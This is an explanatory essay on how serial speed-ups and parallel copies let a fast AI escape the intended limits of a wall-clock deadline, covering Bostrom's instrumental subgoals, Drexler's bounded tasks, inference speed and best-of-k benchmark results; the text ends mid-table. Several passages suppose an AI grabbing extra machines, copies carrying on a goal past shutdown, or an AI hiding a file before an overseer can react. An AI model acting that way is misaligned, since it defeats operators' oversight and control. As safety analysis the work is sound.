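# Time limits on fast AI: how speed and parallel copies get around a wall-clock deadline

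## What a deadline is meant to prevent, and what it leaves free

A wall-clock deadline limits how long an AI system can work on a task, as measured by an outside clock. The system gets an hour, or a day, and then its operator stops the run. Such limits interest AI safety researchers because many worries about very capable AI concern long projects, in which a system spends months gaining money, computers or influence, or works to prevent its own shutdown. A system that will be stopped within a day seems to have little to gain from such projects.

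A one-day deadline limits a human contractor to what one person can do in a day. For an AI, it limits how long everyone else waits for the result but barely limits how much thinking the AI can do in that time. One running instance of a model (a copy) may work through a chain of thought many times faster than a person, and an operator can run many copies at once.

### The five subgoals

The case for deadlines rests on an older idea about why a machine with a harmless-sounding aim might do harm. An agent's final goal is whatever it pursues for its own sake. An instrumental subgoal is something it pursues because it helps to reach many different final goals. The standard account of these subgoals comes from the Oxford philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range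 of final goals in a wide range of situations, so that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He names five:

- Self-preservation: an agent that still exists later can act later to bring its goal about.
- Goal-content integrity: an agent is more likely to serve its present final goals in the future if it still has them then, which gives it a reason to prevent changes to them.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning and more information lead to better decisions.
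- Technological perfection: better tools, faster algorithms included, get more of the wanted result from the same inputs.
- Resource acquisition: matter, energy and computing power can serve almost any project.

None of this requires an agent to value survival or wealth for its own sake. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. In many situations it would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate threats to itself, because both would help it calculate more decimals.

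Summaries of Bostrom's argument often leave out the roles of time and effort. He derives self-preservation from a final goal that "extends some way into the future", and he says that an agent must weigh the benefits of better technology against the effort of getting it and learning to use it. An agent that can't easily acquire resources may not gain enough from having more of them to justify the effort. The thesis is also still disputed. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tested it using decision theory and found that rational agents with randomly selected desires do lean towards preserving those desires, and towards choices that leave less to chance. Bostrom's account is useful for thinking about deadlines because it ties subgoals such as self-preservation to the future that a goal concerns. If that future is shortened, the agent should lose its reason to pursue them.

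### Drexler's bounded-task argument

Eric Drexler, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made that argument in full in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed picturing advanced AI as a growing collection of services that perform tasks, with agents as one product among others, instead of as a single agent with plans for the world. In section 19, he considers what becomes of the five subgoals in that picture.

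Drexler begins with another of Bostrom's theses, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Writers on AI risk usually cite it as a warning, since it implies that a very intelligent machine need not have decent aims. Drexler infers from it that superintelligent capability can serve a small goal, such as translating a single sentence.

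Drexler then argues that the convergence thesis covers a limited set of goals. He reads its phrase "a wide range of final goals" as including only goals of indefinite scope and duration. His example of a goal outside that range is that of Google's translation system, which had no goal beyond the sentence it was translating. Applying more intelligence to that sentence would not have widened the goal.

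The argument depends mostly on Drexler's next claim, that essentially all practical tasks either have bounds on their scope and duration or could have them. He supports this by dividing large undertakings into separate tasks. Providing a service is one task, developing the system that provides it is another, and consulting users, supplying resources, monitoring quality and upgrading the software are others. Each has to finish without undue cost or delay. In his talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) chose a deliberately hard case, military action. He granted that systems for executing tactics would count as agents, but held that they would be "pursuing bounded tasks with bounded goals" while human commanders picked among strategic options. He excludes goals that are explicitly about optimising the world. That exception is larger than it looks, because many ordinary instructions,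 such as "make the company as valuable as possible", are open-ended until somebody divides them into bounded tasks.

In a task of bounded scope and duration, pursuing longer-term subgoals brings no net benefit and wastes resources. For example, a system that only has to translate a sentence would waste effort by seizing a data centre. Developers can therefore suppress such behaviour by training systems for efficiency, and Drexler thinks they can also suppress the off-task modelling and planning behind it.

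"Bounded" in this argument means more than "narrow". Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking around 1990 that a goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess could call for converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. In a footnote, Bostrom describes a similar case, in which an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips could make them and then go on acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32 good ones. It would continue as long as checking had no downside for it and no better option existed.

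A deadline would end the checking, but it would not give the agent any reason to hold back before then, so it falls short of what Drexler proposed. His word "waste" makes sense only if using resources counts against the system. Elsewhere in the report, he says that risks tend to fall when objectives are bounded in space, time and scope, and when the objective function (the score that training pushes a system to raise) penalizes resource use and effects outside the task. The definition of an AI service in a wiki entry revised by Sotala (2020) covers most of these conditions with bounded results, bounded resources and bounded time, of which a wall-clock deadline supplies only the last.

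Suppose an operator tells an AI to find as many flaws in a piece of software as it can by noon. The task has a deadline, but no limit on scope and no charge for using computers. If the AI gets hold of extra machines at nine o'clock, the added speed could make up for the time and effort of getting them by half past nine. Drexler's argument rules out only longer-term subgoals, and for a system that works fast enough, gaining resources may not be a long-term project. How often doing so would be worthwhile depends on how fast the AI is and on what it has to wait for.

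Drexler has since restated the claim, keeping both conditions. His retrospective on the report, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 Years*, says that the classic subgoals are out of scope for "time- and resource-bounded goals". It also adds a complication that he had not anticipated in 2019. Large language models showed that intelligence can emerge without goals, yet the same models readily play an AI with bounded goals or one that proposes plans for world conquest, depending on the prompt. So the goal a model ends up pursuing may not have the bounds that the operator wrote into the task.

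### Cut-off and goal horizon

The cut-off is the moment an AI's run stops. The goal horizon is the latest time at which events still matter to the AI's goal, and it can be well after the cut-off.

An agent might have until midnight to write a company's bid for a contract that the client will award in March. The cut-off is midnight whatever the agent's goal is, but the goal horizon is midnight only if the goal is to produce a good bid by the standards in its instructions. If the goal is to win the contract, the horizon is March.

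Drexler argues that when a system's objectives have a bounded horizon, remote and long-term effects "will contribute no value", so the system gains nothing by steering towards them. A timer cannot produce that indifference. It can stop the agent from acting after midnight, but an agent that wants the contract still cares what happens in March. Bostrom's reason for self-preservation therefore applies: if the agent were still running in March, it could help. Bostrom also points out that software agents can make exact duplicates of themselves, so the survival of one particular instance need not be an important aim for them. Stopping one run does not always stop the pursuit of its goal, because a copy could continue it.

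An overseer can read the cut-off from a run's settings, but the goal horizon isn't listed there. It depends on what the instructions ask for and on what the model learned in training, which is hard to inspect.

### How much work fits before the cut-off

Even when the horizon and the cut-off coincide, the time limit alone does not determine how much an AI can do before then. That depends on three quantities: the real time allowed, *T*, in hours; the serial speed-up, *s*, which is how many times faster than a skilled human one copy gets through the same chain of thought; and the number of copies running at once, *k*.

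One copy then has *sT* hours of subjective time, meaning the time a human would need for the same thinking. Together, the copies supply at most *ksT* hours of labour.

If *T* = 24, *s* = 50 and *k* = 1,000, each copy gets 50 × 24 = 1,200 hours of sequential thinking, equal to thirty weeks' work for a person on a forty-hour week. Together, the thousand copies do 1.2 million hours of work in 24 hours, or about 600 work-years of labour at 2,000 hours per work-year.

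The two totals measure different things, and the larger one is easier to misread. Every task has a serial depth, the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. If a proof takes 1,500 hours of reasoning in which no part can start early, no number of copies at this speed will finish it in a day, because no chain can run longer than 1,200 hours in that time. The 600 work-years given by *ksT* are an upper limit on labour, as the words "at most" in its definition indicate, and don't guarantee results. Copies may repeat one another's work or sit idle until another copy finishes. They may also have to wait for a tool, a person or a physical process that does not speed up with the AI, a delay called external latency.

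A deadline would have to be very short to limit an AI's work as much as it limits a person's. At a speed-up of 50, one copy does eight hours of human thinking in 9.6 minutes. To limit all thousand copies to eight hours of labour in total, the operator would have to stop them after about 0.6 seconds.

These inputs are illustrative, and some forecasters have imagined far larger ones. A chart in the scenario *AI 2027* (2025) includes 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed and, at another point, 300,000 copies at 50 times. The second setting would supply 360 million hours of work a day, or 180,000 work-years. The chart's figures are part of a story about the future, not measurements. The chart also shows that speed and copies draw on the same hardware, so an AI company can run fewer copies fast or more copies slowly.

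Operators can also limit things other than time. Inspect, a framework for testing models from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has separate limits for clock time, working time, turns, messages, cost and tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), as listed on AISI's reference page *inspect_ai*. AISI's *inspect_ai.util* defines working time as clock time minus waiting, such as the pause before a retry when a provider restricts requests. A sample configuration in AISI's *Setting Limits* allows ten minutes of working time on each problem in a hacking test, with thirty minutes of clock time as a backstop. A copy with a speed-up of 50 could have more than eight hours of subjective time in those ten minutes.

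The table sorts the main types of limit by what they cap. "Sequential steps" are the thinking steps in the longest chain across the whole task, and "actions" are operations on the world outside the model, such as sending a message or running a command.

| Limit on | Thinking in sequence (*sT*) | Total labour (*ksT*) | Actions on the outside world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Only if *s* has a ceiling | Only if *s* and *k* have ceilings | No fixed number |
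| Sequential steps | Yes | No: copies work side by side | No |
| Total compute | Loosely: one copy could use it all | Yes, for a given model | No |
| Actions | No | No | Yes |

No limit in the table restricts the goal horizon. Of these limits, only the one on time allows more thinking each year without anyone changing it, because faster chips raise *s* and more chips raise *k* within the same 24 hours.

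## Faster thinking: how much one AI can do in a fixed time

Writers on superintelligence have used serial speed-ups far larger than 50, usually 10,000 or 1,000,000. Those numbers come from thought experiments about simulated human brains. Language models run on hardware with different limits, which engineers can estimate.

### Simulated brains at a million times human speed

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes a speed superintelligence, which Pablo paraphrases in *Speed superintelligence* as an AI that has the abilities of a typical human mind but works much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain detailed enough to think as the original did. In a passage that Milan quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed would read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis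 in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

The arithmetic is correct, with some rounding. At 10,000 times human speed, a book that takes a person eight hours to read takes 2.9 seconds. A five-hour afternoon contains 50,000 subjective hours, or 5.7 years without a break. That is more than a thesis needs, since four years of work at 2,000 hours a year would take 48 minutes. At a million times human speed, an eight-hour day contains 8 million subjective hours, which is 913 years of continuous thought or 4,000 years of full-time work.

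Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, had already used the million-fold figure in 2008. At that speed, a year of thought takes about 31 seconds, and a week is enough for about 19,000 years of it. He was describing what physics would permit, and no machine of the time came close to that speed.

Bostrom's case also rests on comparing electronic components with neurons. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 5* summarises his chapter as saying that the components are ten million times faster and can communicate about two million times faster. Those ratios apply to a whole mind only if the computer needs no more sequential steps per thought than the brain does.

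According to *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a companion page to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. That is a ratio of at least ten million. Even if the work of one neural spike took 1,000 transistor operations in series, a machine would think 10,000 times faster than a person.

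The page does not predict how many operations a full simulation of a neuron would take. Its count also leaves out the computation that decides whether a neuron fires, though the page's guess is that this too needs few steps in series. The argument shows that transistors are fast enough, but it doesn't include a design for a mind that would use them at that speed.

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes an economy run by brain emulations, or ems. He estimates that the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, probably from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. This is because a brain works in parallel. If one processor simulates a thousand neurons in turn, adding a second to simulate half of them halves the time each round takes.

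Hanson's chapter *Scales* looks for the top of this range, the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional. It makes two comparisons:

- Signals travel along human nerve fibres at 0.5 to 120 metres a second, and through circuit boards at about half the speed of light. Electronic signals are therefore between one million and 300 million times faster.
- A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in one and a half trillionths of a second, about 10 billion times faster. If a program needed 10,000 such cycles to compute one firing, the em would run about a million times faster than a brain.

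The second estimate depends on energy and cooling being cheap enough to make the fastest circuits worth using. Hanson's figure of 10,000 cycles is also an assumption, since nobody has written the program. At low speeds, the cost of memory keeps an em's total cost from falling in proportion to its speed. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that an em running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but the same memory, so slowing an em down eventually saves little money.

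If cost is proportional to speed, running faster to meet a deadline costs nothing extra. An em running at 1,000 times human speed rents a thousand times the hardware for a thousandth of the time, so the bill is the same. Hanson expects 1,000 times to be the typical speed. He also expects temporary copies to do most of the work, many on tasks that last a subjective hour, or 3.6 seconds of wall-clock time at that speed. A one-minute deadline would give an em at that speed nearly seventeen subjective hours.

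### What sets the speed of a language model

Within a single chain of thought, a language model must write one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chips must fetch all the weights in use (numbers the model learned in training) from memory. When a model serves one user, fetching the weights takes much longer than the arithmetic.

The time a chip takes to read a model's weights limits how fast the model can write. If a model uses 100 gigabytes of weights for each token and its chip reads 8 terabytes a second, each token takes at least 12.5 milliseconds, so the model can write at most 80 tokens a second. Splitting the weights evenly across eight such chips raises the limit to 640 tokens a second.

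In practice, eight chips would fall well short of that, because they have to keep combining their partial results. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, worked out what this costs. A model consists of layers, which process each token one after another. In Erdil's simpler version of the calculation, every layer needs four exchanges between chips, each hop from one chip to the next takes about a microsecond, and the number of hops grows with the square root of the number of chips. For the 100-gigabyte model, with 80 layers and *N* chips, his formula gives:

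time per token = 0.64 ms × (√*N* − 1) + 12.5 ms ÷ *N*

| Chips | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 ms | none | 80 |
| 8 | 1.56 ms | 1.17 ms | 366 |
| 12 | 1.04 ms | 1.58 ms | 382 |
| 64 | 0.20 ms | 4.48 ms | 214 |

Beyond about 12 chips, adding more makes this model slower. Large groups can link their chips in a tree to shorten the exchanges, so the last row underestimates the speed, but trees also add delays. In Erdil's more detailed formula, every exchange has a fixed delay of 6.8 microseconds. The model's 320 exchanges per token would then take 2.2 milliseconds even if reading the weights took no time, so the model couldn't exceed about 460 tokens a second.

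Erdil used the simpler formula to calculate maximum speeds for several well-known models on Nvidia's H100 chip. Meta's Llama 3 70B, with 70 billion parameters (another word for weights), could reach 234 tokens a second on 26 chips. GPT-4 could reach 56 tokens a second on 173 chips, if an outside report of its design is right. These maximums are for short texts. As a chain of thought grows, the chips must also read back stored results for everything written so far, which slows each new token.

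Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a shorter account of the same work, gives two rules of thumb. Speed falls with the square root of a model's parameter count, so a model four times as large runs at about half the speed. Speed also rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips read memory. The square-root rule fits 2022 measurements that Erdil cites for three sizes of Google's PaLM model: 4 milliseconds per token at 8 billion parameters, 13 at 62 billion and 32 at 540 billion.

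Under the cube-root rule, a tenfold gain in speed would take a thousandfold gain in memory bandwidth, so faster memory is unlikely to produce a million-fold speed-up. Chip makers can also shorten the exchanges between chips, which Erdil finds helps more. The delay is much smaller between chips in the same machine than between machines, so larger machines help too. The H100 machines in his study hold eight chips each, whereas Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* assumes racks of 72 connected chips for Nvidia's newer GB200 and GB300.

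These limits apply to writing, including the model's own chain of thought, which comes out one token at a time. Reading is faster because a model can process the tokens of an existing text together, with a single pass over the weights handling thousands of them. By Erdil's operation counts, eight H100s at full efficiency would need four or five seconds to run a 90,000-word book, or about 120,000 tokens, through a 70-billion-parameter model. A person reading ten tokens a second would need three hours and twenty minutes. Even at half that efficiency, the model reads more than a thousand times faster than the person, so for reading, Bostrom's example is no longer so remote.

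### What speed costs

Eight chips serving one user at 366 tokens a second generate 1.3 million tokens an hour. At $2 per chip-hour, Erdil's assumed rent for an H100, those tokens cost about $12 per million. Newer chips with faster memory rent for more. Providers lower the cost by batching many users' requests together, so that each time the chips read the model's weights, they produce the next token for every request in the batch. If 32 users could share the same eight chips without slowing each other down, the cost would fall below 40 cents per million tokens.

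Batching doesn't reduce speed until the arithmetic takes as long as the memory reads. On an H100 with 16-bit weights, that happens at around 300 requests in Erdil's simplest case, where one chip holds the whole model. With several chips, larger batches reduce speed sooner because the chips have more results to exchange. A provider selling speed therefore keeps its batches small and charges more per token.

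Small batches have a further advantage for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. If a model uses one sixteenth of its "experts" (separate blocks of weights) for each token, a single request needs only that sixteenth, while a batch of 32 requests would need about 87% of the experts if each request's were chosen at random. The 100 gigabytes in the example could therefore be the part of a much larger model that one user's request needs, but a server handling many requests at once would have to read far more.

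Hanson's proportional costs, under which a given amount of an em's thinking costs the same at any speed over a huge range, don't hold for language models. Each further gain in a language model's speed makes every token more expensive, until the same chips can't run it any faster at any price. Epoch AI points out that without the exchange delays, which are the main obstacle, providers could quadruple a model's speed each time they doubled the cost per token.

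Speculative decoding gets around part of the problem by having a small, fast model draft the next several tokens. The large model checks the whole draft in one pass and keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, so one reading of the weights and one round of exchanges can yield several tokens. Epoch AI says this can double the speed without raising the cost or lowering the quality. The gain is limited because the large model discards everything after a wrong guess, and a longer draft is more likely to contain one.

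Specialised chips are designed to ease the memory limit. Groq's chips keep weights in a small, very fast on-chip memory, so a large model has to be spread over many chips. Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer, which replaces many of the links between separate chips with much shorter connections.

In 2024, the fastest speeds Erdil found for conventional chips were about 400 tokens a second for Llama 3 8B, at 20 cents per million tokens, and 150 for Llama 3 70B, at 90 cents. In 2026, OpenAI used Cerebras hardware to offer its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex at 1,000 tokens a second, according to mlechner's *The Economics of LLM Inference*. A coding agent that has to wait for tests to run will not keep up that advertised speed for a whole task.

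### From tokens per second to a human multiple

The serial speed-up of a model that generates 1,000 tokens a second depends on the human rate it is compared with. Epoch AI puts human reading speed at 10 tokens a second, which makes the model 100 times faster. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, so someone speaking at 150 words a minute produces about 3.3 tokens a second, and the model is 300 times faster. A professional who writes 1,000 words of finished prose an hour produces 0.37 tokens a second, which makes the model 2,700 times faster.

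None of these comparisons measures thinking. People do much of their thinking without putting it into words, and a model may spend a thousand tokens checking something that an expert sees at a glance. It makes more sense to start from a particular task. If a skilled human needs *H* seconds for it, and the model writes *v* tokens a second and needs *n* tokens in sequence to reach an equally good answer, then

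*s* = *Hv* / *n*

If a problem takes a person an hour, a model that writes 100 tokens a second and needs 50,000 tokens to solve it finishes in 500 seconds, a speed-up of 7.2. Another model that writes at the same rate but needs only 5,000 tokens has a speed-up of 72. The first model could match it by writing 1,000 tokens a second. Training a model to reach the same answer in fewer tokens can therefore raise the speed-up *s* as much as faster chips can.

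A published token rate doesn't include *n* or measure whether the answer is any good. Smaller models write faster, but a small model that needs ten times as many tokens may finish later than a large one, or never find the answer. For the models and tasks in these examples, a reasonable range for the speed-up is about 7 to a few hundred. The figure of 50 falls within this range and corresponds to about 170 tokens a second on the speaking comparison.

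### Time horizons measure difficulty

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, publishes estimates of models' 50% time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For example, a model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take skilled people ten hours. The figure is easy to mistake for a speed, but it doesn't measure how long the model itself runs. In a January 2026 entry in METR's research *Notes*, Thomas Kwa responds to misinterpretations of the measure and explains its limitations.

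Kwa has also described an exercise in which METR researchers acted as if they had AIs with a horizon of about 200 hours. Such an AI would finish a 200-hour task in four hours with a speed-up of 50, but would need 40 hours with a speed-up of 5. METR would report the same horizon in both cases, but only the faster AI could meet a one-day deadline.

A fast model can still have a short horizon. With a speed-up of 50, a model gets 1,200 hours of subjective time in a day, but if its horizon is two hours, it will probably fail at most tasks that take a person 1,200 hours. It could instead attempt 600 two-hour tasks in a row, but whether they add up to a large project depends on whether it detects its own mistakes. At a 50% success rate, the chance of getting ten consecutive tasks right is about one in a thousand unless something catches the errors. Speed gives the model time to check its work and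 try again, but extra attempts help little if it cannot detect wrong answers.

### How much speed the argument needs

Present models run nowhere near a million times human speed. A million times the speed of human speech is 3.3 million tokens a second, or 0.3 microseconds per token, which is less than the time Erdil allows for a single hop between chips. Even a 10,000-fold speed-up leaves only 30 microseconds per token, and the 80-layer model in the example needs 320 exchanges for each token. To think at these speeds, an AI would need different hardware or a way to do much more thinking per token.

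The objection is right about the hardware, but a deadline can fail at much lower speeds. The table shows how much subjective time one copy gets at each speed, counting 2,000 hours as a work-year. The last column gives the time limit that would limit the copy to the equivalent of eight hours of human thinking.

| Serial speed-up | In one hour | In one day | Limit for eight hours of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
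| 10 | 10 hours | 240 hours | 48 minutes |
| 100 | 100 hours | 1.2 work-years | 4.8 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1,000 hours | 12 work-years | 29 seconds |
| 10,000 | 5 work-years | 120 work-years | 2.9 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 500 work-years | 12,000 work-years | 0.03 seconds |

A one-day deadline stops limiting an AI to small projects once the AI thinks somewhere between 10 and 100 times as fast as a person. At 10 times human speed, one copy can do six 40-hour weeks of a person's thinking in a day, and at 42 times it can do six months' worth. That can be enough to plan how to get more computers or money, since people have carried out large frauds and break-ins with a few months of preparation.

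*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* discusses a room from a Japanese animated series in which a year passes for each day outside, a 365-fold speed-up. The room admits only two people at a time, and nobody can build a second one inside it to multiply the effect. Even with these limits, it would give each occupant a year to meet a one-day deadline. The essay suggests that people who doubt the value of speed-ups are picturing a restricted tool like this one and overlooking how emulations differ from it.

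More dramatic conclusions depend on larger speed-ups. To do a century of full-time research in a day, one copy would need to work at about 8,300 times human speed. Human supervision is also more effective at present speeds than the thought experiments suggest. If an overseer takes 30 seconds to notice something wrong and stop the run, an AI running at 100 times human speed can do the equivalent of 50 minutes of human thinking in that time, which is enough to change a plan or hide a file. At a million times human speed, it can do 347 days' worth, so the claim that no human could react in time to matter is much stronger at that speed.

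The benefit of the larger speedups also depends on how much extra thinking improves results. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, sets out several positions. In the most pessimistic, results grow only with the logarithm of the thinking put in, so going from 100 to 10,000 times human speed adds only as much as going from 1 to 100. In the most optimistic, an AI uses its early gains to get faster hardware and better algorithms, so *s* rises while it works. Yudkowsky leans towards the optimistic end but presents the size of the returns as an open problem. Hanson expects that running ems faster would not by itself do much for economic growth.

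The last column of the table shows where a million-fold speed-up matters most to an operator. At 100 times human speed, the operator can hold one copy to a day's human thinking with a limit of about five minutes, which an ordinary timer can enforce. At a million times human speed, the limit would have to be 0.03 seconds, about a tenth of the time it takes to blink.

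## Many copies attempting the same task

Copies can help an AI meet a deadline even if no copy thinks faster than a person. In the simplest arrangement, an operator gives the same task to *k* copies, lets them work independently, and keeps the first success or the best result. The operator doesn't have to divide the task into parts.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

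1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With a 10% chance per attempt, 20 copies have an 88% chance of at least one success. Seven copies are enough for better than even odds, and 44 give 99%. Harder tasks need more copies, roughly in inverse proportion to the chance per attempt. At 1%, it takes 210 copies to reach 88%. All these attempts can run at once, so their number is limited by money and hardware, not by the deadline.

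The same formula applies to accidents. If each attempt to break into a network has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of setting off at least one. Repetition is safest for the AI when a failed attempt leaves no trace, as with a calculation or a test on a private machine.

### How much sooner the first success comes

Suppose a copy is equally likely to succeed in every hour of work, however long it has already worked. Its time to success then follows an exponential distribution. If the mean is 40 hours, 20 copies get twenty times as many chances in each hour, so the expected wait for the first success falls to 2 hours. Together, the copies still do 40 hours of work on average.

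Most tasks have a minimum length, because a copy must at least read the material and write out the answer. If every attempt takes at least 6 hours and the mean is still 40, adding copies shortens only the other 34 hours. With *k* copies, the expected wait is 6 + 34/*k* hours.

| Copies | Expected wait, no minimum | Expected wait, 6-hour minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 5 | 8 hours | 12.8 hours |
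| 20 | 2 hours | 7.7 hours |
| 100 | 24 minutes | 6.3 hours |
| 1,000 | 2.4 minutes | 6.03 hours |

With a four-hour deadline and no minimum completion time, one copy has about a 10% chance of success and twenty have 86%. With the six-hour minimum, no number of copies can succeed in four hours. Faster copies could, if the six hours are spent thinking rather than waiting. Doubling the speed of 20 copies would cut the expected wait from 7.7 hours to 3.9, while doubling their number would cut it only to 6.9.

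### Copies that fail in the same places

Copies of one model have the same weights, so they have the same gaps in knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes. Their attempts differ mainly because the model usually chooses each token partly at random, so two runs can take different approaches. If a problem needs an idea that the model never produces, running more copies will not solve it.

For a given average score, extra copies help less if the model's chance of success varies from problem to problem. Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of problems when it gets one attempt at each. If it has a 10% chance on every problem, 20 copies will solve about 88% of them. If it has a 20% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest, 20 copies will solve about 49%. If it always solves the same tenth of the problems and no others, 20 copies will still solve 10%. An operator can recover some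 of the lost benefit by giving the copies different instructions or using different models.

### Recognising a success

If one of twenty attempts is right, the attempts are useful only if somebody can tell which one. For some tasks, trying the answer is enough to check it, as when someone tests a stolen password by logging in. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes hacking tests in which the model made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge. Google counted a challenge as solved if any attempt captured the "flag", a hidden item that proves the break-in worked. By that count, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges. In preliminary results, it solved none of 13 newer challenges, which require several stages of an attack in succession.

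Copies can also help with a long chain of tasks if a reliable check follows each one. If each copy has a 50% chance of completing each task, a single copy has about a 0.1% chance of completing ten in a row. If seven copies attempt each task and the check passes a correct result on to the next stage, that chance rises to 92%.

An unreliable check limits how much extra copies help. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of being right, and a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. An accepted answer is then right only half the time. With 20 copies, the operator ends up with a right answer about 49% of the time, compared with 88% if the check were perfect. A thousand copies would raise the 49% only to 50%.

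*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in ten AI agents. Its 496 tasks came from seven existing benchmarks and covered search, coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. Every agent had the tools for all the tasks at once, so it had to work out which tools each task needed. The models all dated from 2025 and included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

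Allowing four attempts instead of one raised the share of tasks solved at least once by about half on average, which would take an agent from 40% to 60%. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance on every task, four attempts would solve 87%, so the smaller gain suggests that the attempts mostly failed on the same tasks.

The agents then had to commit to an answer without seeing the answer key. Li and colleagues tried three methods:

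- The model judged each of its own attempts as right or wrong.
- It compared attempts in pairs and kept the better one each time.
- It chose the answer that most attempts agreed on.

All three scored below the share of tasks for which at least one sample was correct, and in some cases results got worse as the number of attempts grew. Li and colleagues call this shortfall the verification gap. Extra copies can make voting less accurate. If a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, more votes make that wrong answer more likely to win.

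Using GPT-5 as a stronger judge didn't close the gap. It was generally worse at judging the other models' attempts than those models were, and it sometimes rejected a correct answer when it had only one attempt to assess. Li and colleagues suspect that models find their own style of work easier to follow. The self-judgment score calls for some caution because it covers only correct attempts, so it doesn't measure how often a model approves a wrong one.

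The researchers also tested letting one copy work longer instead of running more copies. Whenever an agent tried to finish, they told it to keep going until it had used a set amount of text. Accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell, and in some cases it fell from the start. For the model Qwen3-235B on search tasks, the gains were statistically significant up to 112,000 tokens but not between 112,000 and 128,000. Agents failed some tasks in longer runs that they had solved in shorter ones. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the clutter of a long history and partly to chance, since each longer run started afresh. Asking the agent to summarise its progress, or giving it feedback from GPT-5, improved scores, but accuracy still levelled off.

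Running each of these agents much faster would therefore have brought them to the plateau sooner, but not past it. Starting fresh copies avoids the clutter, but someone still has to choose between their answers.

### RE-Bench: short runs and long budgets

The trade-off between a few long runs and many short ones appeared earlier in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that METR released in 2024. One task is to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. People and AI agents worked on the same tasks, and the scoring gave credit for partial improvement.

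With a two-hour budget, the top AI systems scored four times as high as human experts, but with 32 hours the experts scored twice as high as the AI, according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*. At eight hours, leading models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 ranked between the tenth and fortieth percentile of professional researchers, according to *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about the results. The episode also reports that using a larger budget for several independent runs and keeping the best one clearly improved the models' standing, but didn't bring them level with the top experts.

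A budget of this kind adds up the hours of all the runs, whereas a wall-clock deadline counts only the time that passes while they run. When Google tested Gemini 3 Pro on five RE-Bench tasks in 2025, it modelled a 32-hour budget as sixteen two-hour attempts. With enough hardware to run them side by side, all sixteen would finish in two hours. A two-hour deadline would therefore give one expert two hours of work and the AI 32 hours, so the experts' advantage at equal budgets is weak evidence of who would win under a deadline.

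To calculate best-of-sixteen scores, Google made 24 runs of each task, repeatedly drew samples of 16 and took the best score in each sample. For the one task that hides its scores from the agent, it used the average instead, because an agent that can't see its scores can't pick its best run.

Later models have done better, though the published figures are hard to compare. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) placed that model at about the 24th percentile of human experts with eight hours per task. A year later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reported average scores of 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro, on a scale where a human-written reference solution scores 1. On the fine-tuning task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the reference solution. Google DeepMind still judged the average to be below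 the level at which its safety rules call for a closer look. These scores don't show whether people would now overtake the AI, or at what point, because they compare the models with a reference solution rather than with experts working to the same time limit.

### FrontierMath Erdős: one attempt or many

Mathematics offers a cleaner test of extra attempts because a computer can check a proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 unsolved conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or worked on. An AI has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and a separate program verifies the result. This leaves no verification gap, although a model may find a correct argument and fail to write it in Lean.

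In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models each got one attempt at each of 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. That run cost roughly $20,000. The researchers then gave Astra further attempts, often with more money and with changes to the agent's setup. Across all its attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total, Astra solved five problems.

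| Problem | Successful attempts | Working time of each success | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
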